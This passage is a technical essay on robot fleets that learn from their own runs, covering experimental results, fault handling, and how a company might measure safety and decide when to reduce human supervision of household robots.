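The overlap is the share of the block that lies inside one of the chosen stretches. New blocks start with a priority of 0.5. If a block lies fully inside a chosen stretch, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while the priority of a block fully outside falls to 0.44. Training then uses the first block about 3.3 times as often as the second. After six more failures in which the search doesn't choose the first block, less than half of its boost remains.

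The paper includes a simple model of why this should help. If a task has several independent stages and stage *k* fails with probability *φ_k*, the chance of completing the task is the product of all the (1 − *φ_k*) terms. The immediate benefit of practising a successful example from stage *k* is proportional to *φ_k*², so an example from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps four times as much as one from a stage that fails 10%. The proof covers only one small update and assumes that the search favours the weaker stages.

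An experiment with 16 robots suggests that the search matters in practice. Phone-packing success rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the full method. When training instead sampled all the successful runs evenly, success fell to 64.2%, perhaps because most successful actions come from situations the policy already handles well. Success was lower still, at 57.5%, when the extra second at each end was left out.

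### Results on robots that supplied no data

Yu and colleagues ran 120 trials for each task, split between two robots that had not contributed training data. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded.

| Task | Robots in training | Demonstrations only | After corrections | After learning from the fleet's runs | People teleoperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
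| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The improvement on phone packing, from 79.2% to 98.3%, is too large to be luck. The final policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, so its true success rate is probably between 94% and 99.5%. The test robots were the same model as the training robots and did the same bench tasks, so the results don't show how the policy would do in another building.

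Two features of the trials weaken the comparison with people. Six operators each did 20 trials per task, and their scores on phone packing ranged from 5 to 19 successes. On three of the tasks, including phone packing, more than eight seconds without progress counted as a failure, which penalises an operator who stops to think.

Training on data from a small fleet could make the policy worse. With eight robots, phone-packing success after training was 70.8%, below the starting level. It was 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more recordings, and the experiment can't show whether the variety of robots helped or just the amount of data.

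The policies trained this way also beat the paper's version of RECAP on all five tasks. But RECAP had only one round of training and 458 new phone-packing runs, while the 96-robot fleet completed 9,834, so the comparison doesn't show that the method itself is better.

### A day with 96 robots

The 96 robots worked from 10:37 to 18:30. On average, a new fault interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes. The 30 cases affected 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network problem and nine with hardware such as a joint, a battery or a sensor. The count covers only equipment faults, not failed attempts at the task.

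The fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to the faults because the other robots kept working. Yu and colleagues estimate that it would have lost 14% of its runs if every fault had required a five-minute restart of the whole system. It would have lost about two-thirds of them if each policy update had waited for a run from every robot.

Restarting one robot creates a hazard because the central computer may still be working out an action based on what the robot saw before the fault. That action could arrive after somebody has moved things on the table. The software therefore marks each action with the identity of the robot process that requested it, and a restarted robot discards any action requested by the process from before the restart.

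### What people still have to do

Yu and colleagues claim that a fleet can grow without an equal increase in expert teaching. Their results support this for these tasks, but people still had to assist and supervise the robots. The table compares what each system needs after its first policy is ready.

| System | What the policy learns from | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| π*0.6 | Demonstrations, rollouts and corrections, scored by a value model | Correct some runs |
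| SOP | Demonstrations, new rollouts and corrections | Watch, correct and reset |
| Learning While Deploying | Successes, failures and corrections | Correct some runs |
| HELP | Corrections and the useful parts of rollouts | Watch, correct and reset |
| Collective Experience Learning | The fleet's own successful runs | Label, reset and monitor safety |

Collective Experience Learning does without human corrections only in its last stage. Human corrections raised the average success rate across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and training on the fleet's own runs then raised it to 97.3%. For phone packing, the corrections stage produced 978 successful recordings, in which people controlled the robot 58% of the time. Each task had its own policy, so a company using the same approach would have to repeat this teaching for every new task.

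The 96-robot fleet finished about 24 runs a minute, and a person had to label each run and reset the table. If that took 30 seconds a run, it would keep 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. The robots also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

Correcting the robots might have taken less labour than this. In phone-packing data collected later for the comparison with RECAP, people controlled the robots 4.5% of the time. An average of 65 robots were moving at once, so corrections at that rate would occupy about three teleoperators, not counting the people watching for trouble. The method may therefore have eliminated the work that takes the most training, but not most of the hours people spent.

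Software could take over some of the labelling. HELP already has a model that judges whether a task is finished, and *SOP* suggests using large general-purpose models to detect success. Resets may matter less in a home, where there are new dirty dishes every day without anyone setting up a trial, though someone still has to clean up after a failed run.

Operators also watched for danger throughout the 96-robot run. The method needs some failures to learn from. If the success rate rose steadily from 79.2% to 98.3% during the day, about 1,100 runs failed. Failing to close a phone box does little harm, but the same number of failures with glasses or hot food would be unacceptable in people's homes.

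A robot that calls before it fails will also provide fewer failed runs for the search. A company could instead treat the moment of the call as the end of a failed clip and look for similar moments in successful runs, so that the robot could learn from the trouble without failing first.

**Responsibility for harm.** A company that needs fewer teachers still decides where its robots work and what they may do there. It needs someone with the authority to stop the whole fleet, and it has to answer to anyone the robots injure. Learning from rollouts can make an injury harder to investigate, because the robot may have learned the movement from another robot's run that no operator reviewed. Yu and colleagues' software records which policy version produced each action. A company would also need to record which recordings each version was trained on.

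### Why bench results say little about injuries

The scoring rules in these experiments concern the task. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a robot fails at flower arranging if it moves the vase more than 2 cm, and at stool assembly if it pokes the table. No rule measures how close an arm came to a person or how hard it would have hit one. Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safety modelling as a limitation of their method.

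A reward for finishing the task can encourage dangerous movements, such as reaching across someone's lap because that is the quickest way to fetch a cup.

There were also far too few trials to show that injuries are rare. Even if nobody was hurt in 120 trials, the injury rate could be as high as 2.5% per run, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 injury-free runs. A fleet completing 9,834 runs a day could finish those in about a month, but the policy would have changed many times by then. The result would also apply only to sites like the one where the robots collected the data, not to a home with children.

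### How one error reaches every robot

Fleet training can spread one robot's unsafe movement to the whole fleet. Suppose a robot clears a table by reaching over a seated person, and someone labels the run a success. Another robot then fails to clear a table, and the search selects the first robot's movement as a useful example. Training uses that movement more often, and after the next update every robot is more likely to reach the same way.

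An update that introduces a mistake can spread through the fleet before anyone notices. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues found that half of the deliveries of a new policy took 38 seconds or less, and 99% took 55 seconds or less. The same speed helps when an update fixes a mistake.

Training sometimes makes a policy worse, as it did on phone packing with eight robots. Sending the robots new policies more often didn't help either. In the 16-robot experiment, success was 86.7% with an update every 500 training steps and 75.0% with an update every 100.

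A mistake that all the robots share is harder to contain than independent mistakes. A floor worker can take one robot with a loose gripper out of service, but if the shared policy makes robots grip too hard, every robot may need to stop. The onboard limits on force and speed need to stay outside the training loop so that no update can loosen them.

A company can also try each update on a few robots first. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement in one run out of 500, and each robot finishes a run about every four minutes. Five robots working for about 20 hours would have a 95% chance of making the movement at least once, and would make it about three times on average. All 96 robots would make it about 60 times in the same period.

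Twenty hours is too long to wait if the policy changes several times a day. The company could send every update immediately to robots in a closed training area, and send robots in homes only an occasional version that has passed a new round of tests.

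## Decide when supervision can be reduced

A company whose robots call less often each month will want to employ fewer operators. Calls may be falling because the policy has improved, because the detector is missing more failures, or because the robots are doing easier work.

### Why fewer calls can mislead

Suppose a fleet does 1,000 chores a week, of which 200 are hard, such as clearing a cluttered table, and 800 are easy. Without help, the robots would fail at 42% of the hard chores and 2% of the easy ones, for a total of 100 failures. The detector catches 80% of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 chores, so operators get 125 calls a week. Some months later, they get only 65 a week. Any of the three changes in the table could explain the drop.

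| | Chores that would fail without help | Justified calls | False alarms | Total calls | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 20 |
| The policy improves | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 | 4 |
| The detector becomes less sensitive | 100 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 60 |
| The robots get only easy chores | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 | 4 |

Engineers can recognise the less sensitive detector because its missed failures have tripled. The other two changes give identical totals, so engineers have to compare results for each type of chore. If the robots have been given only easy chores, engineers have no new evidence about cluttered tables.

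Some of the drop may also come from the system's design. In Sirius-Fleet, for example, Liu and colleagues made the novelty detector less sensitive as people intervened less.

Counting the interventions that people start themselves has a similar weakness. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to take over when progress had stalled, largely regardless of how good the robot's latest action was. A robot that learned to keep moving might therefore prompt fewer interventions even if it moved dangerously.

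### What to record instead

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | Watch a random sample of runs without calls, and ask residents what went wrong |
| Harmful contacts | Log contacts above a force limit, and ask people on site about injuries |
| Near misses | Count how often someone came within the protective separation distance while the robot was still moving |
| False alarms | Estimate how often the robot would have managed alone |
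| Waiting time | Time each call until an operator acts, and note where the robot waited |
| Outcomes after intervention | Check whether the robot finished, called again or broke something |
| Exposure | Count robot-hours with a person within a few metres |

Exposure matters because a robot that cleans empty offices at night can log thousands of hours without coming near anyone.

The log should also separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car needs a safety intervention. They found that if the log records only that the software was wrong, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

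*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging human takeovers, automatic fallbacks and emergency stops separately. For each safety-relevant event, it recommends recording the policy's proposed action, the action the safety layer allowed, and the software and hardware versions in use. This doesn't require keeping all the raw video. For example, near misses can be counted from times and distances without pictures of the people involved.

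### The zero-event bound

Injuries should be rare, so a company will often have to judge safety from a record with none. If harmful events happen at a constant rate of *λ* per robot-hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* robot-hours is *e*^(−*λN*). This chance falls to 5% when *λN* is about 3. After *N* robot-hours without a harmful event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*N* per robot-hour.

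A fleet that logs 1,000 robot-hours a day needs 300 days without a harmful event to support a claim that such events occur less than once per 100,000 hours. If one harmful event happens, the upper limit on the hourly rate becomes about 4.7/*N*, where *N* is the total robot-hours logged, and the fleet needs about 474 days in total. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, whose rate is about one death per 100 million miles.

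The bound rests on assumptions that can easily fail in a building:

- Every hour carries the same risk. If someone is nearby for only a tenth of the time, collecting 300,000 hours near people takes more than eight years.
- The hours are independent. Robots with the same policy may work safely for months and then all make the same mistake when residents put up Christmas decorations.
- Someone reports every harmful event. If residents report only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.
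- The company fixes the length of the test in advance.
- The robots, their software and the building stay the same.

The fourth assumption is easy to break by accident. Suppose the true rate is exactly one harmful event per 100,000 hours, or one every 100 days. The chance of 300 clean days from a fixed starting date is only 5%. But a company that restarts the count after every event will eventually get 300 clean days in a row, after about five years on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes more generally that bounds for a fixed number of trials don't hold if testers stop whenever they like.

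Weekly updates violate the last assumption. Each version runs for only 7,000 hours, so a clean week supports a limit of about one in 2,300 hours, which is 43 times too weak. Together, 43 clean weeks limit the average rate across all the versions, but the latest version could still be far more dangerous than the rest.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the uncertainty is a reason not to operate at scale but can only be resolved by doing so. It proposes combining testing with rigorous engineering, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture.

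### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A company that updates its policy often needs ways to check each version that don't take 300 days. The table compares four.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | The new version repeats tests that the old one has taken | Situations that nobody put in the tests |
| Simulation | The new version does thousands of virtual chores | Errors in the simulator, such as how a hose bends |
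| Shadow running | The new version proposes actions from live sensor data while the old one controls the robot | The consequences of its own actions |
| Staged release | A few robots use the new version first | Harms too rare to appear in a short trial |

**Regression tests.** Engineers need to compare individual results as well as the average. After an update, a robot might stop dropping towels but start dropping glasses, with no change in its overall success rate. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested world models, describes a check that accepted any revision of the testing software that didn't lower accuracy. The check accepted one revision that changed the labels of 11 tests and another that changed the labels of 214.

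Small tests can also hide large differences. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports that a robot that succeeds in 10 out of 10 trials could still have a true success rate of 72%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that engineers need about 100 real trials to measure one success rate to within 10 percentage points. To detect a 20-point difference between two policies, they need 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies face the same starting conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the work by up to 70% with a test that lets engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test is faster when they score partial progress instead of only success or failure.

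These methods make it practical to compare task success every week, but not the frequency of rare injuries. Success rates like those in *Learning from Fleet Experience* don't measure such injuries.

**Simulation and shadow running.** A simulator is most useful when engineers also run real trials to measure its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to put confidence intervals on real performance when real trials are scarce. Shadow running suits detectors better than policies. Engineers can apply a new detector to the same run and record whether it would have called the operator, but if a new policy would have gone left where the old one went right, they can't observe what would have happened next.

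**Staged release.** Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), recommends keeping some robots on the old version while others run the new one, so that any change in the work affects both groups. It also warns that a better fleet average can hide a decline on one type of gripper, and that a policy with a higher success rate can do worse overall if it needs more time or help to recover.

Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a camera update leaves task success at 96% but raises the slowest response times from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the limit of 100. If that camera triggered the protective stop, a robot and a person approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s would get about 15 cm closer in the extra 56 milliseconds. The company should restore the old camera software without waiting for the success rate to fall.

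*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares checking a new version of a skill module before release with rolling it back after performance drops. A rollback happens only after robots have used the new version. That delay is tolerable if a robot folds towels badly but not if it injures someone, so a company needs both pre-release checks and rollbacks.

**Reusing old hours.** A company could also give partial credit for hours logged before a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's clean record in winter should count in summer. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, assuming 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. The benefit levelled off as the winter record grew. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so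 a company can't simply apply the same ratio to a new policy.

A better approach for a fleet with weekly policy updates is to leave the onboard safety functions unchanged and measure them separately. Suppose robots make a protective stop for a person once every 100 hours, and the stop fails once in 1,000 times. Harmful collisions then happen about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can support the failure rate with 3,000 staged tests and no failures, and this evidence remains valid after a policy update if the new policy creates similar situations. They can check the stop rate weekly, because a fleet running 1,000 robot-hours a day should make about 70 stops a week. If a new policy made robots move into people's paths twice as often, they would make about 140.

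This calculation covers only harms that the protective stop can prevent, so it leaves out falls and spilled drinks. A policy update may invalidate the old evidence about those harms. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the share of critical hazards that have a protection that doesn't depend on the learned policy.

### What would have happened without the operator

When an operator takes over, no one sees what the robot would have done next. If the chore then goes well, the operator may have prevented a failure or interrupted a robot that would have succeeded. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

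Engineers can estimate the missing outcome in three ways.

**Replay.** A team can recreate the moment before the intervention in a simulator and let the robot continue, to see what would have happened without the operator. Salako and Muhammad describe this approach for self-driving cars, but caution that the answer depends on the simulator and may not be definitive. If other people or vehicles were nearby, the simulator also has to predict how they would have reacted.

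**Paired runs.** In a laboratory, engineers can run the same scene twice, once with help and once without. *Body and Soul* (2026) did this with a robot policy from Xiaomi, using Astra as the supervisor instead of a person. On a task the policy had never completed unaided, it failed in all ten scenes alone and succeeded in two of them with supervision. The supervisor had also intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without supervision, so counting interventions would have made it look much more useful than it was.

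**Letting the robot continue alone in low-harm cases.** When a robot calls about a towel or an unbreakable cup, the software can randomly select one call in ten and let the robot continue alone. The selection has to be random because operators would tend to pick easy cases. Suppose the robot fails in 60 of 200 selected cases, or 30% (95% interval 24% to 37%). If operators fail on 8% of the calls they answer, their help reduces the risk of failure by 22 percentage points.

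The company can put this figure into the expected-cost rule. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a call, help saves on average 4.4 times the cost of the call, so the robot should keep calling even though it would succeed alone 70% of the time. If a failure costs only three times as much as a call, help saves on average 0.66 times the cost of the call, so the robot should stop calling for that chore.

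Nobody should run this experiment with a robot on a staircase or near a child. The company can study those situations only through replay and staged tests with dummies, so it will know less about these interventions than about any others, even though they matter most.

### The case for reducing supervision sooner

Waiting for proof also has drawbacks. If a fleet makes 200 needless calls each shift and each stops a robot for a minute, the fleet loses more than three hours of work per shift. A stopped robot may also block a corridor. Needless calls intrude on residents' privacy and make operators less attentive.

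Human interventions can also make things worse. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, 30.1% of human takeovers moved the robot further from completing its task. Each participant's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of their corrections. Participants used a simplified controller in simulation, and the researchers judged progress against one learned solution, which may have penalised valid alternatives. But the participants were familiar with teleoperation, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

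In *Body and Soul*, the supervisor had intervened in every task that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. In one case, Astra told the robot to fetch the spatula it was already using to stir corn.

Demanding proof of safety only for unsupervised robots would also be unfair. A company that can't show an injury rate below one per 100,000 hours without operators probably can't show it with operators either. An operator is too slow to prevent most collisions, so watching a robot vacuum an empty room adds little protection. Companies can reasonably reduce that kind of supervision early, but they have much less reason to do so where an operator can see danger coming, such as before a robot climbs the stairs.

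### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, the argument is valid only if sound evidence supports every claim (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026).

The safety case for a robot in a building might include the claim that it won't trap anyone's fingers. The evidence would include gripper force tests, which would have to be repeated whenever someone changed the gripper. If the company plans to remove operators, the safety case also has to show how the robot deals with failures alone. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) sets out this requirement for robots at nuclear sites.

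Frequent updates make a safety case expensive to maintain. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that this work is still largely manual, costly and prone to error. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points to safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds during operation.

Measuring a robot's rate of unsafe actions again after release can give warning before the rate exceeds the allowed limit. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a robot may take unsafe actions in at most 1% of runs. At release, it did so in 4 of 1,500 runs, which gave an upper confidence bound of 0.61%. Later, it did so in 10 of 2,000 runs, which gave a bound of 0.85%. The robot still passed, but with less than half the original margin. The increase could be due to chance, so the right response is more testing.

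### A staged reduction for one apartment block

Suppose ten humanoids work in the apartment block with the shared staircase. They log 80 robot-hours a day, 20 of them near people. Collecting 300,000 clean hours near people would take 41 years. The plan therefore has to rely mostly on fixed limits, tests of the safety functions and near misses. The numbers below are examples.

| Stage | Supervision | Entry criteria |
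|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator watches every run | 3,000 staged protective stops without a failure |
| 2 | Robots call for help, and operators also watch one run in five | The detector caught at least 48 of 60 failures in stage 1, nobody was hurt, and operators answered 90% of test calls within a minute |
| 3 | Robots call for help, and operators also watch one run in 50 | Three months in stage 2 with no harmful contact, at most two near misses a week on average, and no type of chore getting worse |

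Catching 48 of 60 failures is evidence that the detector's true detection rate is above about 70%. That is enough for towels and vacuum hoses, because the safety functions have to protect people when the detector fails. Three months without harm in stage 2 add about 1,800 hours near people, which is only enough evidence that the robot causes harm less than once every 600 hours. A trial of that length can reveal a badly unsafe robot, but it is too short to show that serious injuries are rare.

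The company should move each type of chore through the stages separately, starting with vacuuming empty rooms. The fixed limits on stairs, hot drinks and shared lifts apply at every stage, and so do the company's legal duties.

Any of these events sends the affected chore back to stage 1:

- a harmful contact;
- a robot that blocks an exit without calling;
- six near misses in one week;
- a protective stop that fails;
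- a change to the sensors, brakes or grippers that engineers haven't retested.

If near misses average two a week, a trigger set at six or more in one week would go off by chance only about once every 60 weeks. If the average rose to six, it would go off in more than half of all weeks. After a harmful contact, every robot with the same policy, including those in other buildings, should stop doing that chore until someone has investigated.

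Restoring supervision of all ten robots takes up to ten operators, and a company in stage 3 may have only one or two on duty. It needs reserve operators it can call in, or it has to park enough robots that the operators on duty can watch the rest.

One named person should decide when to move to the next stage, with a named deputy for absences. Yang and colleagues recommend exactly one accountable owner for each safety-critical decision. Software can help. In *RoboLineage* (2026), it compares a new policy with its predecessor and recommends releasing it, holding it, rolling back or collecting more data, but a person confirms the decision. The decision-maker's pay shouldn't depend on cutting operator costs. Any operator, floor worker or resident should be able to stop a robot immediately, and any operator should be able to restore supervision without asking permission.
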